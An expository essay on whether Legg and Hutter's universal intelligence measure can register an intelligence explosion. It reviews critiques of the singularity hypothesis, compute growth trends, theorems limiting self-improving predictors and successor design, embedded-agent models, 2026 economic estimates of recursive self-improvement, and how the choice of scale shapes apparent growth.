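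Υ cannot follow this curve for long, because the curve eventually passes any maximum. Even a score a thousand times the human one is possible only if people score below a thousandth of Υmax. In the earlier example with three environments, the best agent scored only about 2.2 times as much as one that pressed buttons at random. An agent could therefore be far better than people in nearly every environment without scoring orders of magnitude higher. Supporters who claim increases of that size need a different measure. Thorstad makes a related point about hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

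Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported it by arguing that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing machines. Both objections are convincing. The thesis must also fail eventually on Υ, because an agent that started at 0.1 could improve by 10% at most 24 times before another such step would take it above 1.

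Thorstad's positive case rests mainly on signs that progress gets harder. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty to less than one. Bloom and colleagues (2020), whom he cites, found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure performance.

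Yudkowsky's sum still converges when the figure for Moore's law is included. Spread over about 21 doublings, an 18-fold increase means that each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. The sum would stop converging if the work at least doubled each time, but a 14% increase only moves the infinity point from four years to about 4.7. So acceleration is possible even if ideas get harder to find.

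Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose computing speed first doubles in two years, and a tenth of that time goes into building factories and waiting for experiments. If this part always takes the same time, no later doubling can take less than 2.4 months, so computing speed can double at most five times a year. It would never become infinite, but it could still grow up to 32-fold every year.

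Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that when AI systems improve AI systems, faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once rounds of improvement could not get any shorter, which makes a curve that rises to infinity somewhat less likely. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do by enough to matter for safety.

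*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, describes the singularity hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This claim is weaker than the one Thorstad attacks, because it doesn't include an increase in intelligence of several orders of magnitude. Someone could therefore accept Thorstad's case against hyperbolic growth and still expect this rapid progress.

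### Tenfold growth in effective computing power

Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They start instead from existing growth trends. Their main quantity is effective compute, which counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra hardware. If a new method needs half as much computation to get the same result, effective compute doubles.

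| Source of growth | Increase per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times |
| All three multiplied together | 11.25 times |

They round the total down to ten. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest AI training runs. The estimate for algorithms is the least certain figure in the table. Some researchers put it at six, which would raise the total to 22.5. The trend in computing power per dollar goes back six decades, but the other two factors have been measured over only about one. Genewein and colleagues warn that the errors compound. If tenfold growth continued for ten years, effective compute would increase by a factor of ten billion.

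Much of this growth could be a speed explosion in Hutter's sense. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual drop, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many more people could afford to use today's best systems, which alone would have large economic effects. But each system's Υ would stay the same, because it would still make the same choices.

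Estimating how fast intelligence would grow requires knowing how it depends on effective compute. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth in compute produces only linear progress. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold each year. If better AI systems speed up AI research, growth could become hyperbolic for a while. Genewein and colleagues think a definitive answer is impossible, though they note that performance on many tests has recently improved faster than linearly.

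Genewein and colleagues respond to the problem of ideas getting harder to find by comparing human researchers with artificial ones. Training more human researchers takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers away from other work. If the number of copies it could run for the same money grew tenfold each year, it could run that many at the original cost after about 15 months. This is a good reply for the part of research that consists of thinking. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the copies would still have to run experiments and collect data, which takes longer in some fields than in others.

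In finite systems, rapid growth usually slows down long before it reaches infinity, and the result is an S-shaped curve. World population is Thorstad's example. It grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known paper from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026, but growth has since slowed, and the United Nations has projected about 11 billion people in 2100. On a scale with a maximum, any sustained rise must level off in the end. The simplest equation for an S-shaped curve on a scale from 0 to 1 is

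dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I)

When I is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As I approaches 1, growth slows toward zero. The table starts both curves at 0.01 and sets r so that exponential growth doubles the score every year.

| Year | Exponential growth | S-shaped growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| 6 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
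| 8 | impossible (2.56) | 0.721 |
| 10 | impossible (10.24) | 0.912 |

After two years, the exact values differ by only 3%, which a real measurement could easily miss. It is therefore hard to tell from early progress where a rise will level off. If the score at first doubled every month instead of every year, the S-shaped curve would have the same maximum but would rise from 0.01 to 0.912 in ten months.

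Genewein and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on whether research speeds up faster than further progress gets harder. They say the difference between these two rates is hard to measure at the start. With low confidence, they think AI will either level off before the human level or pass it fairly smoothly and reach a weak form of superintelligence. They could not rule out an intelligence explosion, which might make the transition much faster.

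## What the measure says about machines that improve themselves

In Good's account of an intelligence explosion, a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. This process is hard to plot on Legg and Hutter's scale because Υ adds up the rewards of an agent's whole life. Each agent therefore has a single score, which stays the same even as the agent improves.

### One policy, one score

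Suppose a program plays badly for 1,000 rounds, rewrites its own code, and plays well from then on. The agent is the program's whole rule for choosing actions, so it includes both the bad moves after short histories and the good moves after long ones. Another program might contain both ways of playing from the start and switch at round 1,000 without changing its code. If the two programs make the same choice after every history, they are the same agent and have the same Υ.

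Self-improvement raises Υ, because a program that gets better collects more reward in its later rounds. But the score includes those rounds from the beginning. If a program is going to teach itself chess next year, its score today already includes next year's games. A graph of Υ against time would therefore be flat for every agent, even one in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Υ also ignores computing time, so a program that spent a century redesigning itself before its first action would have the same score as the finished design.

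This scale can show growth only if the thing being scored changes. One option is to score each new version as a separate agent. In the earlier example with three environments, the generalist might design a successor that follows the same crude rule but also plays the board game perfectly, and that successor might then design the best possible agent.

| Generation | Left pays (weight 1/4) | Alternation (weight 1/8) | Board game (weight 1/32) | Score |
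|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.271 |
| Generalist with board play | 0.75 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.302 |
| Best agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.406 |

In terms of Υ, Good's argument is that an agent with a higher Υ will design a successor whose Υ is higher still. The definition of Υ doesn't ensure this. Design can be a task in a computable environment, where the agent writes a program and the environment runs it on some test problems for a fixed time, then rewards the agent according to the results. But such an environment needs a long program, so it has very little weight, just as chess does. The machine that is best at design could therefore have a modest Υ, and a machine could score higher than its own designer while being worse at design. Whether design ability and Υ rise together depends on the machines people actually build.

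The other option is to keep the same agent and ask how much reward it can still expect after a given history. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, write Υ as this quantity for the empty history, so it extends naturally to later ones. The remaining reward shrinks as the agent collects it, so a fair comparison divides the agent's expected reward by what the best agent could expect after the same history. Suppose someone draws one of the three environments, each with probability proportional to its weight, and gives it to the generalist.

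| History so far | Best agent can still expect | Generalist can still expect | Generalist's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.667 | 67% |
| Pressed left, earned ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Pressed right, earned nothing, no board | 0.667 | 0.556 | 83% |
| Pressed left, earned nothing, no board | 1 | 0.667 | 67% |
| A board appeared | 1 | 0 | 0% |

After its first success, the generalist's expected future reward falls from 0.667 to 0.5, although it will make no more mistakes. Its share rises from 67% to 100%, but would have dropped to zero if a board had appeared. A rising share can mean that an agent has learned something, or only that it happens to be in an environment that suits it.

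One can combine the two methods by copying an agent partway through its life and scoring the copy. A copy of the generalist that remembers just earning a reward for pressing left will press left first. It earns 1 in "left pays" and ⅔ in "alternation", so it scores 0.333, compared with 0.271 for the original.

Engineers do something similar when they test a trained model. This explains why Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI should be compared with a learning algorithm. AIXI's Υ is a lifetime score that includes all its early mistakes, so the matching figure for a language model is the lifetime score of its architecture and training algorithm together. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same training data, because otherwise the model has seen perhaps trillions of words that AIXI has not.

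Genewein and colleagues sort self-improvement into kinds by analogy with human evolution, and these kinds require different scoring methods. "Genetic" improvement changes the code or hardware, so it produces a new agent that needs its own score. "Memetic" improvement comes from reusable results such as proofs, software tools and training data, which become part of an agent's history. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. In "cooperative" improvement, specialists free up resources that support more specialists, and the whole group is scored as one agent.

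### Powerful predictors must be complex

Scoring each successor afresh does not settle whether a machine can keep producing better ones. Two theorems in Chapter 5 of Legg's thesis bear on this question. Legg wanted to know whether a computable method could be simple and still be nearly as general as Solomonoff's incomputable one.

In this chapter, a predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and always produces a guess for the next one. It can learn to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so the results don't depend on hardware speed.

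No predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor p, one can write a program that runs p and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, and the program is only slightly longer than p. It follows that a predictor that can learn every computable sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n bits, minus a constant that does not depend on n (Theorem 5.3.3). If p were simpler than that, this sequence would have a complexity below n, so p would have to learn a sequence that it always gets wrong.

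The theorem concerns learning all such sequences. A tiny predictor can learn some very complex ones, such as a million random bits repeated forever, because it only has to detect the repetition.

Predictors close to Legg's limit exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. A predictor with h built in can run all the programs of up to n bits until h of them have produced enough output, and then copy the first one that agrees with the data. Eventually, every program that stops producing output drops out, and from then on every prediction is correct. For n = 1,000, this predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. Finding h is difficult because it requires knowing which programs stop producing output. One could write a predictor for each of the 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible values of h, and one of them would work.

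Legg's Theorem 5.6.1 applies to any consistent system of axioms and rules that can express the statement "predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits". When n is above some level m, the system cannot prove this statement for any predictor, even where it is true. This implies that, for large n, nobody could prove which predictor can do this.

The proof uses a hypothetical program that searches through every possible proof in order. When it finds a proof that some predictor can learn all sequences of up to n bits, it prints that predictor and stops. The program is short because it needs only the number n and some fixed code for checking proofs. Writing n takes about 10 bits for a thousand and 20 for a million. If the program ever stopped, it would be a short description of the predictor. But by Theorem 5.3.3, such a predictor has no description much shorter than n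 bits, so the search never stops when n is above some threshold m. The argument needs slightly more than consistency, because the system must also not prove false statements about predictors. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and reference machine.

He extends both results to agents, which must predict rewards to choose actions. Extremely general computable agents are therefore complex, and beyond some level nobody can find them by proof.

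### Designing a successor by proof, search and experience

If a machine designs its successor in isolation, using only its own code, then that code plus an instruction to run it fully describes the successor. The successor's complexity can therefore exceed the machine's by only a small constant. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, reports a similar result by Mahoney for a series of versions. The nth version is more complex than the first by at most on the order of log n bits, because the first program and the number n are enough to reproduce it. A million generations would add around 20 bits. If the first program is 1,000 bits long, then, constants aside, Theorem 5.3.3 implies that none of those million versions can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 2,000 bits.

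Good's argument can survive this result, because a successor can be much better without being much more complex. Legg's theorem applies to predictors that succeed on every sequence up to some limit of complexity, while Υ is a weighted average. The sequence that a 1,000-bit predictor always gets wrong has a weight of roughly 2^(−1000), or 10^(−301), so this failure alone has almost no effect on Υ. AlphaZero also became far stronger without becoming much more complex in this sense, since it improved by computing from a fixed design and the rules of the game.

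The sequences that require complex predictors also take extremely long to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point onwards, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. That predictor is far too slow to use, but any sequence it cannot learn must break this limit infinitely often. At a billion steps per second, 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years, so a machine is unlikely to meet such a sequence in the physical world. Legg acknowledges that limiting only the time for generating sequences makes prediction in his sense trivial, and that a realistic theory would have to limit the predictors too, which makes the mathematics much harder.

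Real designers are not isolated either. A machine that reads, runs experiments or tosses coins takes in information that its own code does not contain, so the limit on complexity applies to the code and that information together.

A designer also doesn't need a proof, because it can try out variants and keep whichever does best in tests. Legg concluded that the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. Genewein and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, systems that have found new algorithms this way by using a language model to guide a search through possible programs.

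Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. It would pass over many good successors, but a machine that relies on tests instead of proof will sometimes adopt a bad one. Yampolskiy worries that small errors could build up unnoticed over many generations, and says that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. The second claim is too strong for tasks with a clear result, since even a weak chess player can see that a program beats every grandmaster. But the problem is serious in research and planning, where judging an idea may take almost as much ability as having it. Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

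### When an ideal machine knows more than its child

Samuel Alexander proves in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) that, under certain conditions, a machine that creates another machine on its own must be more intelligent than its creation. He measures intelligence by mathematical knowledge rather than by Υ.

His scale uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity: 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, then ω, ω + 1 and beyond. Some programs represent ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything represents 0. If a program prints only programs that represent ordinals, it represents the smallest ordinal above all of theirs. So a program that prints the program for 0 represents 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever represents ω. A machine can recognise some of these programs as representing ordinals, and its score is the smallest ordinal above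 all of theirs.

Suppose that machine X creates machine Y, and that three conditions hold:

- Both machines are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true.
- X knows Y's code.
- X knows that Y is truthful.

X can then write a program P that prints every program Y would ever list as belonging to the family. Because X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list belongs, and so P does too. P stands for an ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's score. Since X recognises a program that stands for Y's score, its own score must be higher.

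X never has to run Y, so the result holds even if simulating Y would take too much time or computing power. It also covers a machine that rewrites itself, if the machine knows the new code and knows that the new version is truthful. Alexander argues that a machine that prints an exact copy of itself is not a counterexample, because an ideal truthful machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness, and so could not know that the copy was truthful.

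Ordinals cannot decrease forever. A machine with a score of ω could create one with a score of a billion, but at most a billion further generations could follow. A line of machines must therefore end if each machine knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander named his result after the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which says that no line of organisms can continue forever if each generation has only one parent.

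Two machines might avoid the law's limit by each writing half of a child's code and keeping that half secret. If they trust each other, both can trust the child, but neither knows its full code, so the proof no longer applies. This may only postpone the problem, because if a single machine created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from the parents', the child must score below that machine.

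In the earlier and more formal *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander concluded that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion". The theorem supports little more than that. The condition that X knows Y to be truthful is very demanding. Engineers who train a neural network have its complete code but don't know that it is truthful. Alexander's proof also considers what Y would list if it woke up in an empty room, so it leaves out whatever Y later learns from the world. He accepts that a child might be faster than its parent and better at solving problems. Such a child could have a higher Υ than its parent but a lower ordinal.

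### Putting the agent inside its world

All these results treat the designer as reasoning about code. A real self-improving machine also has to reason about its own hardware, its own future behaviour, and the people who might switch it off. AIXI cannot do this properly because it considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, which rules out every world that contains it.

Besides being incomputable, AIXI is defined on the assumption that it will choose the best action in every future round, whatever happens in the meantime. It would therefore expect no benefit from a better processor, and if someone were about to smash its processor, it would still plan as though it could go on choosing actions afterwards. Orseau and Ring point out that neither AIXI, nor its computable version AIXItl, nor the Gödel machine can predict that someone outside will change its code.

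They rebuilt the measure in stages, first combining Υ with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition of rationality, which limits an agent to what a given computer can do. In each round, the agent has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory to choose both an action and the program it will run in the next round. This makes choosing a good successor an explicit part of behaving well.

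A further model puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. No agent can then be guaranteed to eventually do as well as any other, because for every agent there is an environment that detects its code, never rewards it, and always rewards every other agent.

Finally, they let the environment do the agent's computing. The agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides, so it no longer needs a separate time limit. The only remaining limit is a maximum length for the first program, which represents how much code the programmers are willing to write. The best agent is the first program with the highest expected value over everything that follows, including changes to the machine it runs on.

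Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a patch of cells, and it scores a point for every moment that one pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from elsewhere can destroy the heart, so a good starting patch has to detect and avoid them. After a while, there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

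Self-improvement has value in this framework because a faster or better-protected program can earn more reward. But the framework still assigns the initial program a single value for its whole lifetime, so a graph of that value would still be flat. It also provides no method for finding such a program.

An agent that regards its future versions as part of the world can also make new errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who found that a simple approach based on formal logic can lead such an agent to put off an important task forever. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. It proves that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it sees no need to press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses it. Yampolskiy notes that the same reasoning could indefinitely delay a useful change to the agent's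 own code.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, address the problem that AIXI's list of possible worlds leaves out AIXI itself. Their agents consider "universes" that contain both the agent and its surroundings, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. These predictions become accurate only if the true universe is on the agent's list. The paper meets this condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program that queries the oracle about its own behavior and then does the opposite would normally cause a contradiction, like the one in Turing's proof. The oracle avoids this by answering such queries at random.

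An agent that has to predict its own behaviour can learn that similar agents behave similarly. Suppose two copies of it play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Under conventional game theory, each should betray the other. These agents can cooperate, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. This makes Hutter's society of near-AIXIs easier to study, and it might affect how a machine deals with its successors. But the ideal agents still have unlimited computing power, so although the theory can describe machines that model one another, it doesn't show how quickly they could improve.

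### Evidence from AI research in 2026

The speed of improvement is an empirical question, and AI systems now do enough AI research for economists to attempt an estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, a much weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. They reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines can design better machines. Later improvements may be harder to find, so even complete automation of AI research might not be enough.

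Their basic model follows two effects of better algorithms. Better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI systems, which then help with the search. Suppose that:

- a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms directly changes the rate of new improvements by a%,
- the same rise makes AI systems c% more capable, and
- a 1% rise in capability increases the rate of new improvements by b%.

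Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

With made-up values of a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the total is 0.7. Improvements continue, but the percentage growth rate falls. If b rises to 0.9, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate increases. These strengths can change, so the acceleration may not last.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% and fourfold at 15%. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration now. But they describe the 9% estimate as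 rough and think the figure has been rising, so it could reach 15% soon.

A burst of acceleration could also be brief. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the other parts soon become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Some individual processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

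Better information would have to come mainly from the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much computing power laboratories spend on running AI systems for research. Laboratories do report individual successes. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, say that the company's AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved chip circuits. These examples are good evidence that AI contributes to AI research, but a poor guide to how much it contributes, because companies can choose which successes to announce.

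None of this evidence uses Υ, and faster AI research does not necessarily mean that machines are becoming more generally intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the process going. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at making training code efficient, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, while improving much more slowly at everything else.

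## How the choice of scale makes progress look explosive or gradual

The claim that intelligence will explode is about how large the improvements will be, and their measured size depends on the scale. Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which one scratches which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but in laboratory tests diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, which is only about twice as hard as topaz. Mohs numbers therefore give the order of hardness but not how much harder one mineral is than another. Degrees Celsius do measure the size of differences, so the step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°, although 20° is not twice as hot as 10°.

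A monotone rescaling changes the distances between scores but keeps their order. Squaring, for example, turns scores of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9. The claims "AIXI ranks first" and "each machine is better than its designer" remain true after any such rescaling. However, "each improvement is larger than the last" may become false, and so may Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because both compare differences in intelligence.

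Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) ranks two agents by intelligence but doesn't measure how far apart they are, so its method can't distinguish an explosion from slow progress. It treats the comparison as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there. Counting votes doesn't work with infinitely many voters, so Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical rule for which groups of voters win: for every group, either that group wins or everyone outside it does. If no single environment is allowed to decide the result, no finite group can affect it either. An agent therefore gains nothing by doing better in a thousand simple environments, whereas under Υ a handful of them can settle the ranking.

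### A rise to 1 and a rise to infinity

Hutter illustrates the problem with his chess program whose score I equals the time t, so it reaches perfect play (a score of 1) at t = 1. He then rescales the score to 1/(1 − I).

| Time t | Score I | Rescaled score 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 1 | grows without limit |

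The programs and dates are the same in both columns, but only the second contains a mathematical singularity. Hutter doubts that this singularity corresponds to a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one that scores t, and a perfect program seems 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more.

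The same rescaling removes the levelling off from the S-shaped curve in the earlier discussion of growth. On that curve, the ratio I/(1 − I) doubles every year, and Hutter's rescaled score is this ratio plus one. The levelling off therefore depends on the scale as much as on the machines. For any single record of steady improvement, one can choose a scale on which the graph is a straight line.

Rescaling cannot always produce a singularity, though. If a score rises towards the maximum forever without reaching it, its rescaled value is finite at every date. A singularity appears only if machines get arbitrarily close to the maximum by some definite time, which would take infinitely many improvements. In practice, only finitely many different machines of a given size can exist, so the best of them has a finite score on any scale that assigns infinity only to the maximum.

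Dates do not depend on the scale either. If a machine matches the median human in January and its successor outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts that September, the two events are eight months apart on any scale. The two levels that Genewein and colleagues define by comparison with people could serve as landmarks of this kind. People would still have to judge whether the distance between the levels is large enough to call the change an explosion, but they can argue about that without agreeing on a formula.

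### What could justify a scale

Hutter defends his preference for the original scale by appealing to intuition, but the appeal is fairly weak. A rise from 0.500 to 0.501 does look tiny, but an equal rise from 0.998 to 0.999 halves the distance to a perfect score of 1.

A better reason comes from how Υ treats chance. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between two rules gets the average of their scores, so with rules that score 0.2 and 0.8 it scores 0.5. On the rescaled version, 1/(1 − Υ), the two rules score 1.25 and 5, which average 3.125, but the coin-tossing agent scores only 2. Only linear rescalings, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, keep this averaging property. So if the aim is to measure expected reward, the distances between scores on Υ are meaningful, and 1/(1 − Υ) distorts them. This holds only for someone who accepts the rewards and the weights 2^(−K).

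Engineers may care more about the resources an agent needs. They could score each system by the effective compute required to build it, but then intelligence would by definition grow as fast as effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the score would grow exponentially, while its base-10 logarithm would rise by one each year. Genewein and colleagues write that Υ is smooth with respect to computing power, given ideal algorithms. A smooth curve can still be flat or steep, so this doesn't show whether more computing power brings large gains.

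A third option is to look at effects on the world. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right with probability I, and one error ruins the job.

| Success per step | Average attempts up to the first error | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90% |

The middle column is Hutter's 1/(1 − I). The rescaled numbers are useful for work like this because a gain of 0.09 turns an agent that almost never finishes into one that often does. If a person could easily correct errors as they occurred, the original scale would describe the agent's value better.

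Hutter remarks that a tiny lead near the maximum might decide which agents survive. He compares this to sports in which a split second determines the winner, though he calls the analogy weak. Repeated contests support the point more firmly, because a small edge in each round can make overall victory nearly certain. An agent that wins each round with probability 0.505 is ahead after 10,000 rounds about 84% of the time, and after 100,000 rounds about 99.9% of the time.

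An agent with a higher Υ score may still lose a competition for resources, because a narrower agent may be better at seizing them. A more worrying possibility is that a large advantage could barely affect the scores. Two agents could do equally well in every environment up to some level of complexity, and one could outperform the other in every environment beyond it. Their scores might still differ by less than a millionth, because the more complex environments have so little total weight.

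### Opponents that keep getting harder

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) objected that Υ gives less weight to environments with longer programs, even though they are usually harder, and that people do not judge human intelligence this way. Hibbard also objected that Υ counts rewards from the first round, whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges them. An earlier alternative by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe dealt with the first problem but used only finitely many environments, so Hibbard thought it could not distinguish between agents above some level.

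His own measure uses a guessing game between a predictor, which is the agent, and an evader, which is the environment. In each round both choose 0 or 1, knowing each other's earlier choices. The predictor wins the round if the two choices match. It passes an evader if it wins every round from some point onwards, so early mistakes don't matter.

In the version for finite machines, level m contains every evader with at most m internal states. The agent's score is the highest level at which it passes all the evaders. An evader with one state has no memory beyond the predictor's last guess, so there are only four at level 1:

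- always play 0
- always play 1
- repeat the predictor's last guess
- play the opposite of the predictor's last guess

Hibbard describes a predictor that passes any chosen level. It simulates every evader on the level's list, copies the next move of the first one still on the list, and crosses off any whose simulated move was wrong. For example, suppose the list has the four evaders in the order above, the opponent is the one that plays the opposite, and an initial guess of 0 starts the game. The predictor guesses 0 in round 1 and is wrong, which eliminates "always 0" and "repeat". It then follows "always 1", which is right in round 2 and wrong in round 3. This leaves only the actual opponent on the list, so the predictor makes no more mistakes.

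Every finite predictor has a finite score. A predictor with s states loses to an evader with s + 1 states that tracks the predictor's state, works out its next guess and plays the opposite. A predictor therefore cannot pass the level equal to its own number of states. The scale has no maximum, however, because some larger predictor passes each level. Hibbard also records the round t by which the agent has learned to beat every evader at its level, and ranks the faster learner higher when two agents are at the same level.

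Progress on this scale can be slow even though the scale has no maximum. There are (2m)^(2m) ways to build an evader with m states, which is 256 for two states, 46,656 for three and about 10²⁶ for ten. A predictor that simulates them all needs roughly 3,000 times as much computation for level 11 as for level 10. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that step would take about three and a half years, and the step from level 20 to level 21 about four. A more efficient predictor might advance faster, but with this one, exponential growth in computing power produces less than linear growth in intelligence on this scale.

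Hibbard's other version allows machines with unlimited memory and sorts evaders by how long they take to choose a move. Each level has a time limit f(n) and contains the evaders that, from some move onward, always choose their nth move in fewer than f(n) steps. The limits come from a list of primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute if it fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. Hibbard suggests beginning with small limits. For example, levels 1 to 100 might have constant limits of 1 to 100 steps, and levels 101 to 200 might have limits of n, 2n, and so on up to 100n steps. The limit stays the same or rises from each level to the next.

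He proves that an agent whose own computing time has a primitive recursive bound gets a finite score, and that such agents exist above every level, so this version of the scale has no highest score. The bound matters because a slower but still computable predictor could pass every level, which would leave it without a finite score. It would go through all the programs with such a bound, always following the first that fits the moves so far.

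### Growth rates in place of levels

The level numbers also depend on the order of the list. If two agents each cope with a kind of evader that defeats the other, the order of those two kinds on the list determines which agent ranks higher. Alexander and Hibbard took up this weakness in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021). The general idea is to judge a predictor by how quickly the running times of the opponents it can beat are allowed to grow. They separated this idea from Hibbard's rather arbitrary numbering of the growth rates.

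One of their alternatives uses big-O notation, which computer scientists use to group functions that differ at most by a constant factor in the long run. It assigns each agent a class of growth rates instead of a number. All the limits from n to 100n fall into one class, so an agent that climbed from level 110 to level 190 on Hibbard's list would have made no progress on this measure. Some pairs of growth rates also can't be compared because each repeatedly overtakes the other, so the measure may rank neither of two agents above the other.

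Other alternatives number the growth rates with the ordinals that Alexander used for his result on successors. In the slow-growing hierarchy, levels 0, 1, 2 and so on stand for limits of 0, 1, 2, … steps per move. Level ω, the first after all of those, stands for n steps, ω·2 for 2n, ω² for n², and ω^ω for nⁿ. In the fast-growing hierarchy, level 0 stands for n + 1 steps, level 1 for 2n, and level 2 for n × 2ⁿ, while level 3 outgrows nⁿ. An agent that learns to beat exactly those opponents that keep within nⁿ steps has passed infinitely many levels of the slow-growing hierarchy, but only levels 0, 1 and 2 of the fast-growing one.

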